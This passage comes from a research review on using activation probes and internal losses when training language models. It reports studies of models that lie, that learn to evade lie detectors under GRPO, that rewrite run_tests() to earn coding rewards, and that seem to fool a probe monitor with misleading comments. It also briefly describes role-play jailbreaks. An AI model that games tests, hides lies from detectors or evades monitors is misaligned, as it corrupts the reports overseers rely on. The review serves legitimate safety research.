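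| Model | Main test | Treasure Hunt | Escape Room | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% | 0.593 → 0.315 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training left Mistral's MT-Bench score about the same and lowered the other two models' scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

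These are large changes in behaviour, but they don't follow the distance closely. Gemma almost stopped deceiving Bob, yet its average distance did not change. After seeing this, Carauleanu and colleagues measured the attention layers instead and found that the distance there had fallen from 11 to 7.67. The loss acts on those layers, so the fall is unsurprising and does not show whether the rest of the network had come to represent self and other more alike.

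The honest answers also have a simpler possible explanation. A model asked which room it should enter to get an object will name the room with the object in it. If training makes a question from Bob look like a question from the model itself, the model may learn to name that room whoever asks, without any change in how it regards Bob. Some answers fit this explanation. One trained model directed Bob to the room with the espresso machine and added that the plastic fork in the other room was "a decoy to mislead others".

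Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob by asking where Bob thought an object was. Accuracy stayed at 100% for two models and fell to 95.2% for the third. But both rooms in that test contain the same valuable object, so the test can't detect whether a model has learned to name the room with the valuable object, which is always the honest answer in the three deception tests. A useful control, like the one Shrestha and colleagues used for image regions, would be to train the model to match pairs of prompts unrelated to self and other, and check whether deception still falls.

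The same doubt applies to their experiment with small networks that steer agents around a game. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a second agent follows it. Carauleanu and colleagues compared the first agent's activations when the follower was out of view with those when they placed the follower in view. The average distance between the two distinguished agents trained to lure the follower into a trap from honest ones with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes, and perfectly over more. But the honest agent heads straight for the goal whether or not anyone is following. Its activations may change little because it ignores the follower, which is not what the term "overlap" suggests.

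### Training on activations or on outputs

Neither RMU nor self-other overlap shows that a loss on activations works better than ordinary training on outputs. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in extra text, such as a role-playing scenario, to get around the model's refusal. The model behaves well on the plain prompt, without the wrong answer or the extra text, so its response to that prompt can serve as the target for the prompt that includes them.

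Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) applies this to outputs. The model answers the plain prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) applies it to the hidden layers. Its loss is the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h_{l,t}(wrapped) − sg[h⁰_{l,t}(plain)]‖²

where h⁰ comes from the original model and sg again blocks the gradient. The fixed target closes off the rescaling shortcut from the first section, because shrinking the activations on the wrapped prompt usually moves them away from the target.

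Irpan and colleagues first tested whether replacing a model's activations would improve its behaviour. They ran Gemma 2 2B on questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, and overwrote its activations at every layer and position of the prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only one layer, it did so 65% of the time. Matching the activations closely enough should therefore improve behaviour.

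Training could only approximate this. Applying the loss at every position made training unstable, so the loss covered only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's wrong suggestion, how often jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm test, and how often the model answered harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Each cell gives the figures for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order.

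| Model | Resisted suggestion | Jailbreak succeeded | Answered harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 64 / 62% | 54 / 17 / 2% | 95 / 93 / 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 82 / 80% | 71 / 14 / 4% | 93 / 95 / 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 73 / 74% | 89 / 72 / 34% | 98 / 100 / 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 80 / 80% | 76 / 56 / 11% | 97 / 100 / 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89% | 68 / 52 / 3% | 98 / 95 / 73% |

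The methods performed about equally well on sycophancy. On jailbreaks, BCT was much stronger for every model, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The last column is based on only 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop for Gemini is too large to dismiss. Part of that drop comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs, since some BCT runs lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. Using both losses on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

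They then tracked both losses while Gemma 3 4B trained on the sycophancy data. ACT kept the activations for the two prompts close together but barely lowered the output loss. BCT lowered the output loss but increased the distance between the activations. The two models ended within a percentage point of each other in resisting wrong suggestions, although BCT would have seemed to make sycophancy worse if judged by activation distance alone.

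This is consistent with the overwriting experiment, because making the activations identical is only one way to stop a cue from affecting the answer. A network can also register the cue and learn to disregard it later. The comparison of distances covers only one model and one task, but it is unusually clear evidence that an internal quantity can be a good training target without being a good measure of success. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to do much better than BCT, and acknowledged they were wrong.

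### Changing activations without scoring them

Fine-tuning can also teach a model behaviour its trainers did not intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Two methods from the same year try to prevent such side effects by altering the activations during fine-tuning, without adding a term to the loss.

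Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Casademunt and colleagues, identifies directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept. It deletes those directions on every pass through the network during training, but not afterwards, using the same kind of projection as amnesic probing. The deleted part of the activations cannot affect the output during training, so it receives no gradient.

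Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in "Persona Vectors", looks backwards at first. It adds the unwanted trait during training:

h̃ = h + εv

The vector v is the average activation on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that show its opposite, and ε sets the strength. The vector is removed after training.

An example with a single number along v shows why this might work. Suppose the training data fit best when that number is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 5. If the number is deleted during training, it no longer affects the loss, so training does not push it away from 1. If steering adds 6, the total starts at 7, and training lowers the model's own contribution to −1 so that the total is 5. When the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start. Subtracting 4 during training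 would do the opposite, because the model's own contribution would have to rise to 9.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found much of this pattern in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely lowered the score. When they started from a model that was already malicious and continued training it on the same data, steering left it 61 points lower than ordinary training did. The gradient along v also changed sign, from strengthening the trait to weakening it. But blocking the gradient along v reduced the protection without removing it, so the one-number picture can't be the whole explanation.

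Steering away from the trait can backfire. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Drake and Eberstadt did this during fine-tuning and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered them. They ran each condition once, on a 7-billion-weight model.

Both methods can also stop the model from learning what its trainers want. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious advice in capital letters to give the model a harmless habit to learn. The model produced 99.4% capitals after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.8% with preventative steering. Stronger steering removed nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

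Nadaf tested deleting directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. To find the directions before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and compared the resulting activations. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Deleting them only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment, so most of the benefit depended on deleting them during training.

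However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that the two results are not independent, because both come from the same judgement of how aligned the answers are. The experiment therefore can't show whether deletion separates a narrow lesson from its side effects or prevents the model from learning either.

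In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that taught both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous sports advice. They then tested how well each method preserved the first while suppressing the second. Averaged over nine such setups, preventative steering offered one of the better trade-offs among existing methods, CAFT did worse, and their own method did best. Their method trains a small set of extra weights to express the unwanted trait, attaches them during fine-tuning so that the model has less reason to learn the trait itself, and then discards them. Riché and colleagues don't claim to know the size of the improvement, because the uncertainty is large.

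### Penalising the unwanted features instead

If steering prevents a trait by adding it, a more obvious alternative is to penalise the model for strengthening it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. From the features that changed most when Llama-3.1-8B became misaligned, they selected 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

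ReLU(z − z⁰)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z⁰ is its activation in the original. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. Features that counteract misalignment have the opposite penalty, for becoming weaker.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that a suitable penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% across fine-tuning on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became about 4% less likely to do what the fine-tuning taught. Penalising random features worked much less well or not at all. The penalty also gave a better trade-off than preventative steering.

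This is the closest comparison between penalising and steering, but it doesn't show which works better on a given direction, because the two methods may have acted on different directions. The task may also have favoured the penalty. Riché and colleagues warn that when the wanted behaviour is narrow bad advice and the unwanted behaviour is a broader form of it, any method that limits generalisation will look good, including one that would also stop useful lessons from generalising.

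When training continued for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this, so the model was not simply recovering the behaviour in later layers. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer while the model wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment. The layer was therefore still carrying it, evidently in a form that the penalty missed. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on this model, they found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

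## Probe scores as penalties and rewards, 2024 to 2026

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty acted on a model's features through the gradient. Most experiments in this section instead use a probe only to score finished answers, and the model learns from the score much as it would from a human rating.

### Choosing less sycophantic answers

Developers often tune chat models with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can favour sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) attached a linear probe to the reward model's activations and subtracted λ times the probe's sycophancy score from the reward, as in the r − λs of the first section. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward among answers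 to the same prompt.

The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples. The first training set contained only opinion questions, and a probe trained on it treated all agreement as sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with a right answer, where agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

The sycophancy test had a language model comment on a poem three times: first with no hint of the user's opinion, then after the user said they liked the poem, and then after the user said they disliked it. The "positivity gap" is how often the comment was more positive than the first one when the user liked the poem, minus how often it was more positive when the user disliked it. For Starling-LM, a chat model, these figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

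They then had another model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one with the highest reward. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew when they used the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion weights, but narrowed when they included the probe's penalty. A second reward model already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

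The experiment picked the best of 32 comments rather than training the language model. This can only select from what the model already writes, so it puts far less pressure on the probe than thousands of training steps would. The probe was also trained on labelled comments on other poems, so the test was close to its training data. Papadatos and Freedman left the question of what the penalty might make worse to future work.

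### Reducing toxicity in Gemma-3-1B

Wehner and Fritz did train the language model, using the two methods described in the first section. One adds the probe's toxicity probability to the loss. The other uses the probe to sort responses into preferred and rejected ones, and then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The loss falls when the model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was originally, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to that change.

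They tested the models on 100 toxic comments from an online forum, and a separate text classifier judged the replies. Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic, compared with 22% in the other experiment, where the model was fine-tuned on the toxic comments. The last three columns give the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes held out of training, and of new probes trained on the finished model.

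| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
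| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes made the model less toxic and left the probes accurate. The text classifier did slightly better on toxicity, but the same classifier also judged the test replies, which gave it an advantage. Wehner and Fritz did not expect probes to outperform the classifier on a property that is easy to see in the text. They ran each condition once, and the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies out of 100.

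They were surprised that the probes stayed more accurate after DPO with probes than after DPO with the text classifier. They suggest that the model keeps the features the probe reads because it needs them to tell preferred from rejected responses. But both versions finished the scoring before training began, and the model learned only from pairs of texts. Neither version rewarded the model for changing its activations, so the high AUROC is little evidence of how accurate a probe would remain if training did reward that.

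The penalty in the loss acted directly on the activations but barely changed the model's behaviour. The drop from 38% to 35% is well within the noise, and raising λ from 1 to 1,000 didn't clearly help. With the average of ten probes as the penalty, the toxicity rate was 36%, 42%, 39% and 38% at λ = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, compared with 40% with no penalty.

The way they applied the penalty may explain this. During fine-tuning, the probe read the model's activations on forum comments in the training data, not on replies the model had written. The text was fixed, so the penalty could fall only if the model represented the same toxic comments differently, which did not require it to write more polite replies. The AUROC of the single probe used in training fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while new probes reached 0.973, which suggests that the toxicity information was still there but had moved slightly.

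### Lie detectors that help label the data

Deception is a more natural target for probes than toxicity, because a human rater can see toxicity in the text but may not notice a lie. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a scheme they call SOLiD ("scalable oversight via lie detectors"), in which a probe's score helps determine who labels each response. If the probe flags a response as a lie, an expensive, reliable labeller reviews it. Otherwise, a cheap labeller that prefers lies reviews it.

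Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. In one, an app's instructions mention that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the dataset includes a truthful answer and a false one. A response counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the information the model was given.

The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the data. Simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and chose between the two answers with probabilities given by

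P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, but the paper gives 5%.

Suppose the detector catches a share p of all lies. A model that always lies, without adapting to the detector, earns 2 − 3p on average. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns less whenever p is above a third. Every detector in the main experiments caught more than a third of lies, so lying could earn more than telling the truth only if the model learned which lies the detector would miss.

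Whether it learned this depended on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With the rewards above, a group of one undetected lie, two truthful answers and one detected lie has advantages of about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61, respectively. The update reinforces the undetected lie five times as strongly as each truthful answer.

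The rewards came from a reward model trained on the labellers' choices, so the detector was not used during reinforcement learning. GRPO also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of a reference model. The table gives the share of the trained models' answers that GPT-4o judged to be lies.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Strength of KL penalty | Answers that are lies |
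|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 70% | below 0.05 | about 90%, nearly all undetected |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | any tested | below 10% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. A strong KL penalty could keep the model honest with a detector in that range, but mattered much less with one that caught about 90%. With DPO, the deception rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

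Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt, so the model can learn which of its lies earn a high reward. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so the model can learn how often labellers prefer lies in general but has little chance of learning which lies they miss. The results roughly fit this explanation. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the simulated labellers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time.

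Before this training, the Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, mostly where the instructions described the assistant as compromised or where the lie was harmless. A DPO model is therefore somewhat more honest than the original if it lies in 15% of its answers, but not if it lies in 25%. Rates fell below 10% only when the detector caught about 90% or more of lies or, with GRPO, when the KL penalty was strong.

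When Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by training it directly on the true values of 2, 1 and −1, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. A reward model that represents the detector's blind spots more precisely lets the language model gain more from them. Companies have strong reasons to improve their reward models, and Cundy and Gleave point out that reasoning models are trained with ever weaker KL penalties, so two of the conditions that favoured honesty may be hard to maintain.

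Larger models also make better detectors, which has the opposite effect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion weights. They set each detector's threshold to catch 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's answers were lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar trend at high detection rates.

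The detector caught 99% of the prepared lies but a smaller share of the lies the trained models told. Taking the better figure, if 14% of the answers are undetected lies, detected lies can make up at most the other 86%, so the detector catches at most 86% of all lies. For the smallest model, the limit is 66%.

The detectors' performance also depended heavily on the source of their training data. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other collections of lies and truths flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama. For Qwen, a detector trained on one of these collections flagged 43% to 67%. At that rate, the expensive labellers would review around half of all honest answers, so the scheme would save little money.

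Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that rejects flagged answers without review. It worked about as well as the original as long as false alarms were rare. When false alarms are common, it penalises honest answers.

### Penalising a model that rewrites its own tests

In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests, and a model can sometimes earn it by tampering with them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment that allows this. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, which the prompt did not mention.

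An answer that passed the tests earned 3 points, plus half a point for correct formatting. Before training, the model tried to tamper with the tests in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it earned its reward by tampering with the tests on 79% of the test problems, for example by writing a test function that checked nothing. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

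Wong and colleagues then tried several monitors. They either deducted 3 points from flagged answers or left them out of the update. One monitor was a linear probe, trained on the original model's activations on examples of tampering and of honest code. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out data. Another was a program that correctly labelled every answer as honest or not, and they made weaker versions by flipping some of its labels at random. They ran each combination three times.

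| Monitor, used as a penalty | Accuracy during training | Tampering after training | Runs in which tampering took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% | 3 of 3 |
| Program | 100% | about 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Program with flipped verdicts | 90% | 15% | 1 of 3 |
| Probe | 80% | 0% | 0 of 3 |

The probe did better than a nominally more accurate monitor. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of tampering and so discourage tampering before it starts, but they say this needs more work.

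A simpler explanation is that accuracy is the wrong measure here. The runs with the probe's penalty produced at most three tampered answers each, out of about 51,000. Almost all the answers were honest, so an accuracy of 80% means the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of them. It gives almost no information about how many tampered answers the probe would miss.

The monitor with flipped verdicts always missed a tenth of them, and that was enough to make tampering pay. A flagged answer kept only its half point for formatting, while a missed one earned 3.5, so the average reward for tampering was

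0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5. Most honest attempts at these problems failed, so tampering still earned more on average. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for tampering to −0.1, but a larger penalty would also do more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer.

The difference between 0% and 15% also comes from a single run. In most runs, tampering either disappeared or became dominant, and one failure in three runs and none in three could both come from the same underlying failure rate.

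A language model used as a judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the tampering, and its penalty still gave some protection. This supports the idea that missed cases matter more than false alarms for preventing tampering. Models trained with less accurate monitors could solve fewer problems, presumably because false alarms also discouraged ordinary good code.

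Leaving flagged answers out of the update was less reliable than penalising them. Even with the perfect monitor, tampering rose to 0.9%, because correct answers that also replaced the tests were still rewarded. With the probe, one of the three runs failed. The probe flagged more and more answers, which left fewer to learn from, and the tampered answers it missed came to dominate the updates.

That run also showed signs that the model had learned to exploit the monitor. The probe became less accurate as training went on. Wong and colleagues had another language model compare 500 answers from the beginning of the run with 500 from the end, and 500 tampered answers that the probe detected with 500 it missed. The later answers and the missed ones had more and longer comments, more expressions of uncertainty, and comments that misdescribed the code. In a run with the language-model judge, answers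 grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. Each observation comes from a single run, and no one tested whether adding such comments to an answer would fool the probe.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, adds a second environment to the coding one. In this second environment, a model discusses medical questions and is partly rewarded for sycophancy. According to the abstract, the best interventions kept performance close to that of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking.

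### A hidden-state score in the advantage

The probe in that experiment learned from examples of the tampering it was meant to prevent. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to do without such examples. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences contrasting shortcuts with proper work in everyday situations, such as closing support tickets to improve a score without fixing the problem, versus fixing it. They averaged the difference in activations across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and checked it on the other 20.

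They applied it to several small models in a coding environment much like Wong and colleagues'. The direction separated tampered answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style performed close to chance.

During training, they computed each answer's score along the shortcut direction and standardised it within the group of answers being compared. If z is the standardised score, r the original reward and σ the sigmoid, the new reward for an answer with z above zero is

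r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

and answers with z at or below zero keep their reward. GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards. An alternative version subtracts αz from the reward instead.

According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. That token's activations are the same for every answer to the prompt, so they could not distinguish between answers in a group. Presumably the score comes from the answers instead.

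After training with α at 1, the Phi-4-mini model still tampered with the tests in 84.0% of its answers, compared with 24.9% with α at 2. The formula may explain the difference. A successful tampering attempt earns 3.5 before the penalty, and with z at 1, σ(z) is 0.73. If α is 1, the attempt still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for honest code that runs but fails the tests. If α is 2, it earns −1.6, and every answer with an above-average score earns less than zero. With α at 2 and z at 1, the subtracted penalty is weaker, leaving a reward of 1.5 (3.5 − 2), and it reduced tampering less.

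The table shows how often the trained models tampered with the tests. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was asked in general terms whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluation.

| Model | No intervention | Language-model judge | Subtracted penalty | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | – | 47.9% | 18.1% |
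| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | – | 44.0% | 16.0% |

The models also recovered some of their programming ability. When Phi-4-mini could not alter the tests, it solved 1.2% of the problems after ordinary training in the flawed environment and 12.0% after training with the multiplied reward. It solved 15.2% after training in an environment without the flaw.

Tampering in 15% to 25% of answers is still a lot. Wong and colleagues' probe did better on Qwen3-4B, but it had been trained on examples of the behaviour, and the two environments differ. Wu and Tang's method can be used before anyone has collected such examples.

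They also checked whether reinforcement learning changes the shortcut direction. They recomputed it from models trained with and without access to the tests, and the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Neither model had been trained against the score, so the result supports using the direction to monitor ordinary training but doesn't show whether the direction would stay the same if the reward depended on it.

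### When the output can be checked directly

All of these experiments are open to the objection that a probe adds little if a program or a reader can find the bad behaviour in the output. In Wong and colleagues' environment, the program that ran the real tests prevented tampering as well as the probe did, without the probe's false positives on a fifth of the honest answers. Wehner and Fritz's text classifier reduced toxicity at least as much as their probes did. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that monitors reading the conversation would outperform probes on DolusChat, because the facts that expose each lie are in the prompt. Wu and Tang point out that a developer worried about a model rewriting its tests can deny it access to them.

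Researchers choose these settings partly because they are easy to check. To find out whether a probe has made a model more honest or only better at avoiding detection, they need a reliable way to recognise lies without the probe. But this choice also limits how far the results apply to the cases where people want to use probes. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces, and a small model in a simple environment mostly produces crude tricks. A well-disguised trick could be harder to catch with a probe as well as with other checks.

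The case for probes would be stronger on a task where researchers can check some answers but checking every one is impractical. They could then check a sample to see whether the probe works, and train on the probe's scores for the rest.

### Goodfire's rewards for correcting hallucinations

Factual errors can take a lot of work to find. Checking one claim about an obscure aircraft or a court case can take several web searches, and a long answer may contain dozens of such claims. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims and to correct the ones it makes.

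Reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) begins with expensive labels. Gemma wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as history, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, marked the factual claims in them and judged whether each was supported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to fix the unsupported ones. Goodfire trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels. The probes use attention to weigh information from many tokens, which makes them more flexible than linear probes.

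| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Which tokens belong to a factual claim | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction deals with the error properly | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a correction deals with the error properly | 0.88 |

The first two probes find possible errors. When the classification probe gives a claim a high enough probability of being false, Gemma is prompted in a separate context to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable sentence. In an answer about Babe Ruth, for example, a correction changed the number of World Series titles from 12 to seven.

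The other two probes supply the reward:

reward = legibility × substantiveness × probe score

The original Gemma model reads the text and rates the first two factors, legibility (whether the sentence is readable) and substantiveness (whether it stays on the subject). The probe score comes from the retraction probe or the correction probe, depending on which action the model being trained took. Because the factors are multiplied, a sentence that scores 0.95 on the probe but 0 on legibility receives no reward. If they were added, a high probe score could make up for an unreadable sentence.

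Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model trained on this reward alone might have retracted everything. Goodfire therefore added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, and adjusted the constraint's weight automatically during training.

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. Changes to the trained model's own activations therefore affect its score only if they change what it writes. This blocks the rescaling shortcut described in the first section, but not every shortcut, because text alone can make a probe's score misleading, as the stylistic changes in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment did.

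After 360 training steps, Goodfire tested the system on 999 new prompts. It produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, with the probes still running while the model answered. The probes flag doubtful claims, the model writes 32 possible responses to each, and the reward probes help choose the best. The system then inserts the chosen sentence into the answer before the model continues.

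Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the full system deals with 58:

- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 disappear because the inserted corrections change what the model writes next. It no longer builds on the earlier error, and it may also become more cautious.
- 13 are corrected or retracted after the model has made them.

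Only the first figure, the 10% reduction, measures how training changed the model's ordinary answers, and it is the reduction a user would get by running the trained model without the probes. Much of the second comes simply from having corrections in the text. According to Goodfire's summary, inserting the untrained model's corrections already removed about 25 of the 100 through this effect. With the same monitoring, the untrained model achieved a total reduction of around 31%, more than half of the full effect.

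The detection probes also limited the result, because they caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36%, and failed to deal properly with the other 42%.

The reward probes were still useful after training. Goodfire used them to choose among 32 responses, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one, and the shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. It concluded that changing the model's behaviour had been easier than changing its representations. But this comparison used a single run, and training never rewarded the model for changing its representations, because the probes read the frozen copy. The result is therefore good evidence that the probes can be reused after this kind of training, but weaker evidence that they would still work after training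 on the model's own activations. Whether the frozen copy is enough of a safeguard has since been disputed.

Goodfire also checked whether the model had gamed the test. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same, and the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU. Repeated corrections sometimes made the rest of an answer incoherent.

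The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini, with nearly the same prompts and tools, provided both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If Gemini consistently mislabels some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake, training rewards the model for it, and the test counts it as a success. Goodfire checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk.

The probes seem to provide information that the model's own written judgement does not. Goodfire had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, and chose among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings of each response from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's ratings. Goodfire estimates that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, and would have cost about $344,000 using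 Gemini with web search.

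## When a probe score rises and performance falls

Goodfire combined its probe scores with ratings of the text. In a 2026 course project at Stanford University, Yeung and Ramaswamy used a probe's score as a model's only reward. They chose Countdown, the arithmetic task from the first section, because a short program can check every answer. This let them compare the probe's score with the model's actual success throughout training.

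### An accurate probe of correctness

They started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that someone else had fine-tuned on worked solutions, and trained it for 100 steps with the checking program as the reward. This verifier gives 1 to a correct equation, 0.1 to a wrong equation that it can read, and 0 to anything else. The training method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), calculates advantages much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation:

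A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other answers)

Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

The probe was a logistic regression on layer 16 activations at the end of the model's reasoning. Its AUROC on new problems rose from 0.91 for the fine-tuned model to 0.98 after reinforcement learning, so training on the verifier had made correctness easier to read from the activations.

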